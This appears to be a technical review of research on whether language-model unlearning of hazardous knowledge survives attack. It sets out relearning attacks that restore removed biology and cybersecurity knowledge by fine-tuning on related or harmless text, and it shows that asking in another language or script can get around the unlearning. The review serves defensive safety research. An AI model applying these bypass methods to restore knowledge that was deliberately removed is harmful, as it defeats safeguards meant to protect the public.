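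But the gap can be small. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, ten passages from the retain set raised RMU's score to 61.6% and NPO's to 52.7%, and a thousand restored both to the original score. The paper calls these passages unrelated because they don't overlap with the forget set, but they come from neighbouring material such as general biology, so "harmless text from the same field" would be more accurate.

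The ranking of methods also depends on the text used to train the model after unlearning. Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods and found that NPO and other output-based methods generally held up better when the attacker trained on part of the forget set, while RMU and other representation-based methods held up better when the model was fine-tuned for an unrelated task. If a paper runs only one of these tests, its choice of test can therefore determine which kind of method looks more robust.

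It is unclear whether a text's subject matter determines how much it helps recovery. In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, recovery was greater when the text's topic was closer to the unlearned material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so the model took more training steps on some than on others. When they used the same number of steps for each set and recorded the best score along the way, closely related text lost most of its advantage. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as text about Harry Potter.

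Yoon and colleagues then used TOFU to test the effects of topic and sentence form separately. The attacks tried to recover the full names of invented authors. One trained the model on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another trained it on questions asking for different authors' full names, worded almost identically to the target questions. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors recovered no names, while training on the similarly worded questions recovered names after a few updates.

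TOFU's questions follow rigid templates, so the effect may well be weaker for knowledge from a model's original training. But the questions in T and V also share a format, which may be part of why Deeb and Roger's attack works so well. A model can't learn Pac-Man's release date from a shared format, though, so the conclusion that the date was still in the weights holds.

### How far to trust the scores

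A weak attack makes any unlearning method look robust. In one set of trials, *Distance Is Not Enough* varied only the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. One optimiser recovered nothing from any model, and another severely damaged the general performance of all of them. Neither result shows whether the models were robust, but a paper that reported only the first could have claimed a perfect defence.

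Accuracy can also rise after an attack because the attack repairs general damage to the model, so post-attack accuracy needs to be reported with a measure of general ability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a version of Zephyr-7B that gradient ascent had damaged so badly that its general accuracy was 26.3%. Relearning raised its score on the forgotten topic by 16.5 percentage points, but it also raised general accuracy to 54.5%. This suggests that the low score on the topic before the attack reflected general damage more than targeted forgetting.

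Results also depend on the question format, because picking the right answer from four options is easier than producing it, and unlearning can affect one ability without the other. Sondej and Yang tried a loss that lowers the model's raw score for the answer token. It strongly prevented the model from recalling a hazardous answer, but the model could still recognise that answer in a multiple-choice question. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues attacked RMU, relearning easily restored the model's multiple-choice answers, but they couldn't get the model to complete sentences with the forgotten content.

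Which of these matters depends on the threat. Recognition is of limited use to an attacker who doesn't already have the options, so a multiple-choice score may overstate the danger. But in these cases multiple choice is the more demanding of the two tests of whether information has left the weights. Sondej and colleagues later attacked with half the questions and tested on the other half, recording the probability that the model gives to the correct answer instead of counting correct choices. This can detect a partial recovery too small to change the model's choice.

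Multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, also don't fully show the side effects of unlearning. When Fan and colleagues had models write free answers, they found that NPO and related methods often make models forget too much and damage their writing on forget-set questions.

Finally, some WMDP questions are guessable. Sondej and Yang examined why accuracy on some cybersecurity questions in their test set recovered after an attack. The correct option was the longest of the four in 52% of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other 7. A model that no longer had the relevant knowledge could still answer many of the 21 correctly by choosing the longest option, so its score after the attack would overstate its knowledge.

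Those percentages come from a tiny sample, 11 of 21 questions and 1 of 7. If length had nothing to do with recovery, a gap at least this wide in this direction would still occur about 9% of the time. Sondej and Yang also found the pattern by asking a language model to look for any textual feature that distinguished the recovering questions, and such a broad search tends to find some difference. A more solid finding is that the longest option was correct in 12 of the 28 questions (43%), compared with the 25% expected if correct answers were spread evenly across the options by length.

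This kind of guessing can't explain the main result. Every option in the dataset of historical dates is a year, so length doesn't help identify the correct answer, yet the model treated with RMU still regained 88% of its lost accuracy on that dataset.

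## Why unlearning one fact weakens others

If the dates were still in the weights after unlearning, the methods must have made the answers disappear by changing something else. Sondej and Yang argue that the methods mostly changed things that many facts share.

To complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a model has to link France to Paris, know what "capital" means, and know that an answer should follow "is". Weakening any of these makes "Paris" less likely. A forgetting loss that depends only on the probability of "Paris" doesn't favour losing the fact over losing the meaning of "capital". If the model partly loses the meaning of "capital", it will also be less likely to complete "The capital of Spain is" with "Madrid".

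### The overlap between two updates

How far an update aimed at Paris carries over to Madrid follows from the outer product behind every update to an MLP matrix. Take one token, the "is" just before the answer. Let $\mathbf{a}_P$ and $\mathbf{g}_P$ be the activation and the output gradient there when the answer is "Paris", and $\mathbf{a}_M$ and $\mathbf{g}_M$ the same vectors for "Madrid". The Paris update changes the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ by $g_{P,i}\,a_{P,j}$. To find the overlap between the two updates, multiply their matching entries and add up the results:

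$$\langle \Delta W_P, \Delta W_M \rangle = \sum_{i,j} g_{P,i}\,a_{P,j}\,g_{M,i}\,a_{M,j} = (\mathbf{g}_P \cdot \mathbf{g}_M)(\mathbf{a}_P \cdot \mathbf{a}_M)$$

The sum splits in two because the gradients depend only on the row and the activations only on the column. By the same rule, the length of an update is the length of its gradient times the length of its activation. Dividing the overlap by the two lengths gives

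$$\cos(\Delta W_P, \Delta W_M) = \cos(\mathbf{g}_P, \mathbf{g}_M) \times \cos(\mathbf{a}_P, \mathbf{a}_M)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two facts' activations have a cosine of 0.95 and their gradients a cosine of 0.88. Their updates then have a cosine of 0.84, the product of the two. If the gradients had a cosine of only 0.1, the updates would barely overlap (0.095), despite the similar activations. Two facts therefore have clearly different updates if either their activations or their gradients are clearly different. The product rule is exact for one token and one matrix, but a real update combines many of both.

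Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, give the step from overlap to damage. After one small step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$, the loss on any other set of texts $D$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_D \approx \eta\, \langle \nabla L_F, \nabla L_D \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla L$ is the gradient over all the weights. The loss on the forget set itself rises by about $\eta \lVert \nabla L_F \rVert^2$. If the gradients for Paris and Madrid are equally long and have a cosine of 0.84, the loss on Madrid rises 84% as much as the loss on Paris. If Madrid's gradient is half as long, the figure is 42%. The formula describes a single step, and Kim and colleagues use it to predict which texts a step will harm more, not how much damage a whole run will do.

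### Measurements on capital cities

Sondej and Yang computed the update that would make Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" and measured its cosine similarity to the updates for other sentences.

| Sentence | Cosine with the Paris update |
| --- | --- |
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| Napoleon was French | 12% |
| Salt contains sodium | 10% |
| Diamond contains carbon | 8% |
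| Mozart is Austrian | 4% |
| The library is quiet | −1% |

The activations feeding into a middle-layer MLP module looked very similar across different facts, and the output gradients looked somewhat less similar. Most of what the model encodes just before the answer is apparently not specific to France.

Sondej and Yang also report that the Paris update hardly affects false statements. If a false statement differs from a true one only in its answer, like "The capital of Spain is Lisbon", the activation at "is" must be the same for both, because the model has not yet read the answer. By the product rule, any difference in overlap at that token must come from the output gradient.

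Sondej and Yang describe Madrid as unlearned "84% as strongly" as Paris. They computed the 84% from a single pass through the model, without any unlearning. It predicts the effect of a very small unlearning step and assumes gradients of similar length.

Kim and colleagues measured this damage over a complete unlearning run. They taught a model facts about TOFU's invented authors, then used gradient ascent to unlearn some of the facts about 20 of them. After 24 steps, the average probability of the correct answer had fallen from nearly 1 to 0.65 for the targeted facts, 0.90 for other facts about the same authors, and 0.89 for facts about different authors. Sharing an author with a targeted fact made practically no difference to how much a fact weakened. Unlearning damaged facts that the developer wanted to keep, and related facts that a developer might want removed mostly survived.

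Kim and colleagues then expanded the forget set with facts the model had never learned. After 60 steps, the targeted facts ended at about the same probability as before (0.29 instead of 0.31), but facts about other authors fell to 0.41 instead of 0.66. Their explanation is that the model has no stored fact for such an update to remove, so the update broadly changes what the model uses for other answers. The small overlap for false statements does not necessarily contradict this, because the damage depends on the length of the gradients as well as their cosine. Gradients tend to be longer for answers that the model considers unlikely, so they can do considerable harm even at a small cosine.

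Research on knowledge editing, which replaces a fact instead of deleting it, provides another check on the cosine. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, edited facts such as an actor's nationality and tested whether the model adjusted related answers, such as the language he speaks. The gradient cosine between the two facts predicted these adjustments well, with correlations of up to 0.85. But there was no significant correlation for facts that the edit should have left alone. These facts are the closest counterpart to Madrid, so this is a gap in the evidence. The lack of correlation may be partly due to the editing methods, which aim for a narrow change and don't simply follow the gradient.

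Results from unlearning itself fit the prediction better. *GONE* (2026) sorted retained facts by how similar their representations were to those of the forgotten facts, and found a 10% gap in answer probability between the most similar quarter and the least similar. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves a version of this for gradient ascent in linear regression, a much simpler model. There, the damage is concentrated on examples whose inputs point in the same direction as the deleted example's input.

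Learning new facts can also weaken a model's recall of old ones. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) studies a transformer without MLP modules and traces a sudden collapse in its recall of old facts to a shift shared by their representations. Subtracting that shift restored recall of almost all the old facts, and this also worked in a version with MLP modules.

### The same fact in another language

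Sondej and Yang also compared the English sentence about Paris with translations of it. The cosine was 54% for German, 48% for Spanish, 16% for Russian and 4% for Portuguese. They point out that the German "ist" and the Spanish "es" resemble "is". The Portuguese "é" resembles it less. The Portuguese answer is also spelled "Paris", so sharing the answer is not enough for a large overlap. But they used only one sentence per language, so the Portuguese figure could be a quirk.

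In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues tested the transfer with actual unlearning. They taught Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, about the invented authors in one language. They then trained it in English to reply that it didn't know, and asked the questions again in the original language. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how well its answers matched the correct ones.

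| Language of the facts | Score before unlearning | Points lost after unlearning in English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 93 | 90 |
| Turkish | 99 | 55 |
| German | 90 | 41 |
| Russian | 95 | 10 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 |

Turkish is unrelated to English but also uses the Latin alphabet, while Russian is distantly related to English but uses Cyrillic. The alphabet seems to matter more here than the language family, although five languages are too few to be sure.

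In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested 174 combinations of language and script, again mostly with invented facts. After they used RMU in one language, only 18% of the other languages reached 90% removal, and in the worst case the model kept three quarters of its access to the facts. With Gradient Difference, 71% of the other languages reached 90% removal. But its average removal was above 100%, meaning the answers had become less likely than in a model that had never seen the facts, so some of that transfer was probably general damage.

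Changing the script of a question can be enough to get around the unlearning. Skow and colleagues unlearned a fact using Hindi questions written in Roman letters, and the probability of the answer to such a question fell from 0.54 to below 0.001. When they asked the same question in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.98 to 0.96.

Unlearning in English alone can leave much of the knowledge available to anyone who asks in another language. A near-chance score on the English WMDP questions would not reveal this. Repeating the unlearning in every language requires translating the whole forget set, and Skow and colleagues found that the repeated unlearning did more damage to retained facts. Unlearning may work somewhat differently for hazardous biology, because models often learn it from several languages. But *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) also found that unlearning is mostly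 specific to a language, with partial transfer between similar ones such as English and French.

### Filtering weights, rows and columns

Since overlapping updates cause the harm, one remedy is not to update the weights that cause it. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) change a weight only where its unlearning and retaining gradients have the same sign.

Sondej and Yang tried weight-by-weight filtering on facts about capitals. They unlearned "The capital of France is Paris" and used "The capital of Italy is Rome" to find the weights to leave unchanged. They then measured the filtered update's effect on a rewording, "France's capital is Paris" (transfer, which should be large), and on "The capital of Spain is Madrid" (disruption, which should be small). The filter removed much of the disruption but not all of it, because the weights that matter for Rome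 are never exactly those that matter for Madrid.

The outer product explains the shape of what gets through. At one token, each weight contributes

$$(g_{P,i}\, g_{M,i}) \times (a_{P,j}\, a_{M,j})$$

to the overlap with Madrid, which is a number for its row times a number for its column. If the number for a column is large, the harm can run all the way down that column. Sondej and Yang saw this as stripes when they plotted the updates. An example with four weights and invented numbers shows why stripes matter:

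| Weight | Harm to Rome | Harm to Madrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1, column 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Row 1, column 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Row 2, column 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Row 2, column 2 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

A filter that excludes every weight whose change harms Rome removes the first two weights but keeps the third, because changing the third happens to help Rome slightly. This leaves 0.84 of the 3.04 units of harm to Madrid. A filter that excludes the whole first column, where most of the harm to Rome lies, leaves only 0.24 units.

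In Sondej and Yang's experiment, moving from single weights to whole rows and columns cut the ratio of disruption to transfer from 33% to 5%. The experiment used only a few sentences about capitals, so the exact ratio may differ elsewhere. Real updates sum outer products from many tokens, which could blur the stripes, but most tokens contribute little because their gradients are near zero.

Leaving out a column has the same effect as zeroing one entry of the activation, and leaving out a row has the same effect as zeroing one entry of the output gradient. The filter can therefore work on the two vectors before the software multiplies them, which saves memory. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, while the two vectors for a token have 2,000 numbers in total.

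Removing whole entries is still crude because of superposition, in which a model encodes more concepts than its vectors have entries. Each concept is then spread over several entries, and each entry helps encode several concepts. Suppose a vector has two entries, with the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ standing for "capital city" and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ for "France". Setting the first entry to zero turns these into $(0, 0.6)$ and $(0, 0.8)$. This removes only part of "capital city", also removes part of "France", and leaves the two pointing the same way. Projecting out $(0.8, 0.6)$ would remove "capital city" completely and leave "France" untouched, which is why Sondej and Yang switched from deleting entries to projecting out directions.

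### From capitals to biology

The facts about capital cities are an analogy for hazardous facts. Sondej and Yang did not publish the same cosines for biology, and they say only that unlearning hazardous facts "likely" disrupts many harmless biological concepts. The sentences about France and Spain differ in just two words, and two facts about viruses rarely match so closely, so the overlap between typical biology facts is probably well below 84%.

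Direct evidence shows that the damage reaches harmless biology, such as the introductory virology that Li and colleagues' method removed. *PreUnlearn* (2026) measured the damage across many domains and found that it was greater within the forget set's domain than in distant ones.

Sondej and colleagues looked for shared representations in Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the principal components of its activations on hazardous biology texts at one layer and measured how much its activations on harmless biology texts varied along them. The top 50 components, about 1% of the total, accounted for 36.4% of the variance on the harmless texts. When they translated the top components into words, they got general terms such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", along with "the" and "in". Components with little variance responded to much more specialised content.

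An update along the top components will therefore affect much of the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. Sondej and colleagues go further and say these directions are not specific to the forget set at all, but their figures don't quite support that. The hazardous texts varied about four times as much as the harmless ones along the top components, and only about 1.3 times as much along the lowest components the researchers examined. The top components, though shared, therefore also carry much of what distinguishes the hazardous texts.

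None of this shows that sharing causes the damage. Testing that requires changing how much a model shares while keeping everything else as constant as possible. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) set out to do this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. For part of the training, they let biology articles update only a small group of weights in each layer. The longer they did this, the further apart the representations of biology and other topics became.

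They then unlearned biology from all six models with three methods and compared the damage to other topics at the same level of forgetting. With RMU and a variant of gradient ascent, the damage in the best-separated models was about a quarter of that in the least separated one. The third method fine-tunes on harmless text while pushing the weights away from their original values. With it, the damage in the least separated model was only 1.3 times as large as in the best-separated models, and the margins of error overlapped. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, the topics closest to biology, were damaged more than the rest.

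This is the best evidence so far that the mechanism applies to biology, but it has a confound that Wybitul and colleagues partly acknowledge. Their training also concentrated biology in a few weights, which could make it easier to remove even if the representations overlapped just as much. The models were tiny, and they unlearned encyclopaedic biology, which is much broader than the specific facts in WMDP.

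## Why changes to shared representations are easy to undo

Suppose unlearning has made "Paris" an unlikely completion of "The capital of France is", mainly by damaging the model's representation of the word "capital". The link from France to Paris is still in the weights, so anything that repairs "capital" will bring the answer back. Training on "The capital of Spain is Madrid" can do this, because the damaged model also predicts "Madrid" badly, and one way to improve that prediction is to repair "capital". Sondej and Yang explain Deeb and Roger's results in the same way. The attacker trains on facts other than the tested ones, but both sets of facts depend on the same representations, so the training repairs what unlearning broke.

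Retraining on one fact also helps restore other facts whose updates overlap with it, just as unlearning one fact damages the others, because the overlap between two updates is the same in both directions. If the gradients are equally long, a small training step on the Madrid fact lowers the loss on the Paris fact about 84% as much as a step on the Paris fact itself would, while a step on "Salt contains sodium" lowers it only 10% as much. Both figures are cosines between gradients in the original model, and unlearning changes the gradients, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of an attack.

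Harmless training can undo unlearning even without an attacker. When Sondej and Yang applied circuit breakers to cybersecurity facts, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell, then abruptly rose again partway through the run. The retain set consisted of ordinary web pages about computing. They think circuit breakers had damaged general representations that the model also uses to process those pages, so the retain term counteracted the forgetting term and eventually outweighed it.

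### The 0.1% threshold

If repair works this way, forgetting that leaves shared representations intact should survive an attack. Sondej and Yang tested this in 50 runs that unlearned cybersecurity facts from Llama 3.1 8B. They split each run at the point where the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. They recorded the accuracy on hazardous questions at that point, continued unlearning, and then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on other facts until the attack stopped making progress.

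The attacks restored accuracy at most to its level at the 0.1% mark. In a hypothetical case where accuracy starts at 57%, has fallen to 40% when the retain loss crosses the mark, and ends at 27%, an attack might bring it back to 40% but no further. Sondej and Yang conclude that forgetting without disruption lasts and that later forgetting is usually reversible. They argue that this explains why Deeb and Roger, whose experiments tolerated a 5% loss on the retain questions, found so little robustness.

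The pattern is striking, but the threshold is less reliable than it appears. Sondej and Yang found it by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held, so they apparently fitted the rule to the runs that support it. All 50 runs also used variants of their own method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes common directions from activations and output gradients before each update. The variants differed in their losses, learning rates and number of directions removed, and some had no retain training, but none was plain RMU or Gradient Difference.

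Timing is also a confound, because forgetting after the 0.1% mark is more disruptive but also happens later, when the model has already lost much of the knowledge. Sondej and colleagues noticed that their longer runs forgot more before the attack but kept less of that forgetting afterwards, which suggests that late updates are fragile whether or not they disrupt anything. In a later sweep of disruption budgets, they found forgetting that survived at much higher levels of disruption. The 50 runs are good evidence that disruption and fragility tend to go together, but the 0.1% threshold probably doesn't hold in general.

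### How far each direction moves back

Xiao and colleagues recorded the outputs of the MLP modules at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set and computed their principal components. They call the components with the most variance dominant and the rest minor. They then tracked how the outputs on the same texts changed through unlearning and a relearning attack.

Let $o_k$, $u_k$ and $r_k$ be the position of a token's representation along the $k$-th component in the original model, after unlearning and after the attack. The change ratio is that component's share of the total movement during unlearning:

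$$\text{Change}_k = \frac{|u_k - o_k|}{\sum_j |u_j - o_j|}$$

The recovery ratio is the fraction of that movement which the attack reverses:

$$\text{Recovery}_k = \frac{u_k - r_k}{u_k - o_k}$$

A recovery ratio of 1 means that the attack has put the representation back where it was along that direction, and 0 means that it has achieved nothing there. An invented example with two components shows how the ratios work:

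| Component | Original | After unlearning | After the attack | Change ratio | Recovery ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominant | 8.0 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 97% | 90% |
| Minor | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 3% | 5% |

Results in real models were similar. After gradient ascent on cybersecurity facts, most of the movement was along the first few components, and the attack often reversed more than 90% of it. Minor components moved little, and the attack reversed much less of that movement. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with NPO and RMU, with forget sets a quarter of the size, and when they trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

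The change ratio on its own is weak evidence. Dominant components have larger values, so an edit that halved every component would also produce the highest change ratios along them. The recovery ratio is more informative because it compares each component's change during the attack with its change during unlearning. But when unlearning has barely moved a minor component, a little random drift during the attack can alter its ratio considerably.

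The pattern also appeared when Xiao and colleagues added CIR to RMU and to a variant of circuit breakers. CIR made the circuit-breaker variant far more robust, even though most of the movement was still along dominant components. So the change ratio can't fully explain why one method survives an attack and another doesn't. The mismatch may arise because CIR filters the weight updates, whereas the ratios describe the outputs, which can shift along dominant directions even after a filtered update.

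### The two theorems

Xiao and colleagues also derive both patterns mathematically. Their first theorem says that the average squared change along a component is proportional to its variance $\sigma_k^2$, apart from a small noise term:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u_k - o_k)^2\right] \propto \sigma_k^2 + O(\tau^2)$$

A component with a hundred times the variance of another therefore changes about ten times as far. The second theorem gives the recovery after $T$ steps of the attack, where $s = \sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the direction and $c$ is a positive constant:

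$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c s T}$$

In a 10-step attack, the exponent for a dominant component with $cs = 0.5$ is −5, so recovery is 99%. For a minor component with $cs = 0.005$, the exponent is −0.05, so recovery is 5%.

This explains the difference in speed, but it doesn't mean the protection will last. If the attacker continues for 1,000 steps, the exponent for the minor component also reaches −5 and recovery there reaches 99%. According to the formula, forgetting in minor directions only makes the attack a hundred times longer, which may still be practical when the fine-tuning run is short to begin with.

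Xiao and colleagues therefore add an argument about what the attacker's data contain. Along a dominant direction, texts on the same topic tend to agree, so their gradients add up. Along a minor direction, each text has its own value. The value for France and Paris has little to do with the one for Spain and Madrid, so the gradients from many different facts mostly cancel out. With $\rho$ for the share of a component's variance that texts on the same topic have in common, and $B$ for the number of texts in each training step, the ratio of useful signal to noise is roughly

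$$\sqrt{\frac{B\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

For 16 texts, this is 12 if $\rho$ is 0.9 and 0.4 if $\rho$ is 0.01. The part of a minor component that belongs only to Paris isn't in a training set about other capitals, so training on that set for longer doesn't recover it. But this lasting protection depends on $\rho$ being close to 0 for minor components, which Xiao and colleagues assume.

Both theorems assume that small changes to the weights shift the representation linearly, so doubling the change doubles the shift. The proofs also assume that a training step on one text shifts the representations of all other texts equally. Taken literally, this means training on the Madrid sentence would move "The library is quiet" as far as it moves the sentence about France, which is hard to reconcile with the cosines for those sentences. Xiao and colleagues defend this assumption as a simplification that shows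 how recovery depends on variance, and as reasonable for modest numbers of small steps. However, their attacks on the hazardous topics ran for 100 passes through the data, which is more than a modest number of steps. The theory also concerns the inputs to an MLP module, while the main measurements were of its outputs. The theorems make the observed pattern less surprising, but they don't independently confirm it.

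### Where the attacker's update lands

Sondej and colleagues simulated an attacker who fine-tunes for 50 steps and measured how much of the attacker's weight update lay along the top 50 of their principal components for hazardous biology texts. They made the same measurement on the updates from four older unlearning methods, including Gradient Difference and NPO, and from their own method, RepSelect, which weakens the top components of an update before applying it.

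In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 34% for the attacker, 33% to 41% for the older methods, and about 6% for RepSelect. In Qwen 3.5 9B, it was between 50% and 62% for the attacker and the older methods, and about 4% for RepSelect. The gap was narrower in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, where the share was 17% to 27% for the attacker, depending on the layer, and 8% to 10% for RepSelect. Sondej and colleagues conclude that the older methods change the model exactly where a fine-tuning attack does.

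These percentages cover only the part of each update that lies along the 400 components Sondej and colleagues analysed. If an update were spread evenly over those 400, the top 50 would receive 12.5%. The 36.4% of harmless-text variance attributed to the top 50 must also be a share of the variance along those 400, because the same researchers' table gives the top 100 only about 14% of the total variance on harmless texts. The top 50 are still the most heavily used directions on harmless text, but most of the variance lies outside them.

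The attacker's update also reaches the components that RepSelect edits. If 34% of the measured update goes into the top 50 components, the other 66% goes into the next 350, where RepSelect puts about 94% of its own update. This overlap doesn't show that the attack undoes RepSelect's changes, because two updates can affect the same components and still point in different directions.

The simulated attacker also trained on the forget set. In the original model, the first step of ordinary training on a text is the exact opposite of the first step of gradient ascent on it, so a large overlap between this attacker and Gradient Difference is partly due to the setup. In the attacks that test robustness, Sondej and colleagues use different questions for training and evaluation.

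They also prove a bound on the overlap. Let $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ now stand for the singular values of the forget-set gradient, which measure how strongly the gradient acts along each of its main directions. If unlearning avoids the top $k$ directions completely, the fraction of the attacker's squared update that can interfere with it is

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

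With singular values of 10, 5, 2 and 1, avoiding the top two directions leaves a fraction of 5/130, or about 4%. This assumes that the attacker's update is a multiple of the forget-set gradient, or at least has the same top directions, which is most plausible for a single step on very similar data. The bound applies only to the fraction of the update, so an attacker who trains for longer can still make a large change in the remaining directions.

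### Moving the edit and restricting the attacker

The measurements so far show that fragile forgetting, dominant components and the attacker's updates occur together. To test whether an edit's location makes it fragile, Sondej and colleagues confined the unlearning update to one band of components at a time, from those with the most variance to everything beyond the first 1,024. Updates in the lower-variance bands generally caused more forgetting before the attack, and the attack reversed less of it.

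Qwen 3.5 9B was an exception on texts about animal abuse, a dataset for removing a harmful tendency rather than facts. Editing the high-variance bands caused more forgetting at first, but the attack also undid more of it, which fits the account well.

These experiments limit disruption but not the size of the edit. A band that disrupts less can therefore take a larger update before it reaches the limit, and that update may be harder to undo just because it is larger. In a related control, Xiao and colleagues removed equal numbers of dominant, middling or random directions, and removing the dominant ones gave the most robust result.

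Sondej and colleagues also tested an attacker who could train only outside the top 512 directions of the attack's own gradient. Biology unlearning with RepSelect had lowered the probability of the correct answer from 16.0% to 2.0%, and ordinary fine-tuning brought it back to 3.8%. The restricted attacker reached 2.7% at best, and the largest step size destroyed the model. Training in the minor directions therefore seems to be a poor way to recover the missing answers, at least when the attacker trains on other questions. But excluding any 512 directions might weaken the attack, so a control with random directions would make the result more convincing.

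### An attacker who has the exact facts

All these explanations assume that the attacker's data are related to the missing facts but don't contain them. If the training set includes "The capital of France is Paris", the gradient contains whatever is specific to Paris, and nothing cancels it out. The attacker can then teach the model this fact like any other new fact. The second theorem suggests that this could be slow if the change has to go through minor directions, but the attacker doesn't have to restore the original representation and can use any direction that works.

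None of the three papers measures this, because all of them keep the tested facts out of the attacker's data. This is the right way to test whether knowledge is still in the weights. It is also realistic for an attacker who has general textbooks and needs the model to supply what they leave out. An attacker who already has all the facts gains less from restoring them to the model, although the retrained model could still help to explain or combine them.

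Xiao and colleagues tested an attacker who had a copy of the original model. The attacker trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original's MLP activations on four fifths of the facts, and the test used the rest. When the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent, accuracy returned to 58.6% in cybersecurity and 64.7% in biology, slightly above the original model's scores. When it had been unlearned with the circuit-breaker variant of CIR, accuracy reached only 35.8% and 31.8%. Nobody with the original model would need to attack the unlearned one, but the test is useful because the attacker had an exact target for every activation on the training facts. Even so, the attack did not restore most of the CIR model's accuracy on the other facts.

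### Is the knowledge behind a removable inhibitor?

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest instead, in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, that unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and adds an inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses the knowledge in certain contexts. If one inhibitor covers all the hazardous facts, an attacker who trains the model on some of them removes the inhibitor, and the other facts return too.

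Qian and colleagues demonstrated the effect in two toy models. In the first, a classifier with 145 weights learned to distinguish clusters of points on a plane from a uniform background. They made it unlearn two groups of clusters, A and B, by relabelling them as background, while it kept a third group. Accuracy on A fell from 100% to 2%, but retraining on B alone restored accuracy on A to 93%. In the second model, a one-layer transformer learned which of three tokens tends to follow which. Unlearning lowered its accuracy on A from 91% to 33%, and retraining on B raised it to 76%.

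Qian and colleagues also varied how much the groups overlapped in the classifier. More overlap led to more recovery. Recovery dropped considerably when they assigned whole neighbourhoods of clusters to the same group, which put A and B further apart. This is direct experimental evidence that sharing makes unlearning reversible, though only in a model with 145 weights. A transformer reduced to its token embeddings showed little or no recovery of this kind. They don't fully explain that result, but different tokens share almost nothing in such a model.

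The inhibitor account and the shared-representation account explain the attack in largely the same way. An inhibitor that covers many hazardous facts has to detect something they have in common, which could plausibly be the directions along which hazardous texts vary strongly. Training on some of the facts would then reverse the change along those directions, as Xiao and colleagues observed. Their theorems use only the variance on the forget set, so they are compatible with either account.

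The accounts differ over disruption. Training on some hazardous facts can restore others as long as the facts share something with one another. Disruption occurs when they also share it with harmless text. An inhibitor that responds only to hazardous topics could therefore leave general performance intact and still be easy to remove. Refusal training is close to this, since it does little damage to general ability and fine-tuning readily reverses it. Sondej and Yang's rule that forgetting without disruption lasts therefore can't hold for every method, even if it held in their 50 runs with CIR. Low disruption may still be necessary for robust unlearning.

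### Sharp loss surfaces

Fan, Jia and colleagues developed another explanation in 2025, based on the shape of the loss surface. The loss on the forget set is like the height of a landscape where each position is a setting of the weights. Unlearning moves the model uphill, and if the slope is steep, a few small steps of fine-tuning take it most of the way back down.

Xiao and colleagues connect this picture to the shared representations. A weight change along one activation direction and one output-gradient direction has a curvature $\lambda$ on the attacker's loss surface, which they approximate as

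$$\lambda_{ij} \approx \alpha_i \beta_j$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the average squared activation along the first direction on the attacker's data, and $\beta_j$ is the average squared gradient along the second. After $T$ steps of the attacker's training, the fraction of the unlearning change that remains is about $e^{-\eta\lambda T}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Directions that many texts use strongly have high curvature $\lambda$, so training quickly undoes changes along them.

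The product also gives a possible reason to filter both vectors. If unlearning moves to activation directions whose mean square is a tenth of the average, and to gradient directions chosen the same way, the curvature falls a hundredfold. In the earlier example, recovery after 10 steps would fall from 99% to 5%. The real gain could be smaller, because the derivation treats the loss surface as a fixed bowl with the original weights at the bottom and assumes that the filter removes the same directions that dominate the attacker's data.

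On this reading, a sharp loss surface and shared representations are two ways of describing the same weakness, the first in terms of the weights and the second in terms of what the model encodes. The two descriptions suggest different remedies. A developer can flatten the loss surface around the unlearned model or make the edit in directions where the surface is already flat. Flattening has had mixed results in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

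## How Collapse of Irrelevant Representations works

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) changes the weight updates rather than the loss surface. Before each update, it removes the directions common across the forget set from the activations and output gradients, leaving mostly what is specific to the facts the developer wants to remove.

### The algorithm

Sondej and Yang repeat these steps for each batch of forget texts:

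1. Run the texts through the model, compute an unlearning loss and work backwards from it.
2. At each MLP module in training, save every token's incoming activation and output gradient.
3. Remove the mean direction from each activation, then the top principal components. Do the same to each output gradient, using its own mean and components.
4. Multiply the cleaned vectors together and add up the products over all tokens. The result replaces the weight update that the training software would normally compute.
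5. Rescale the update to a fixed length and apply it to the weights.
6. Optionally, train on a batch of retain texts.

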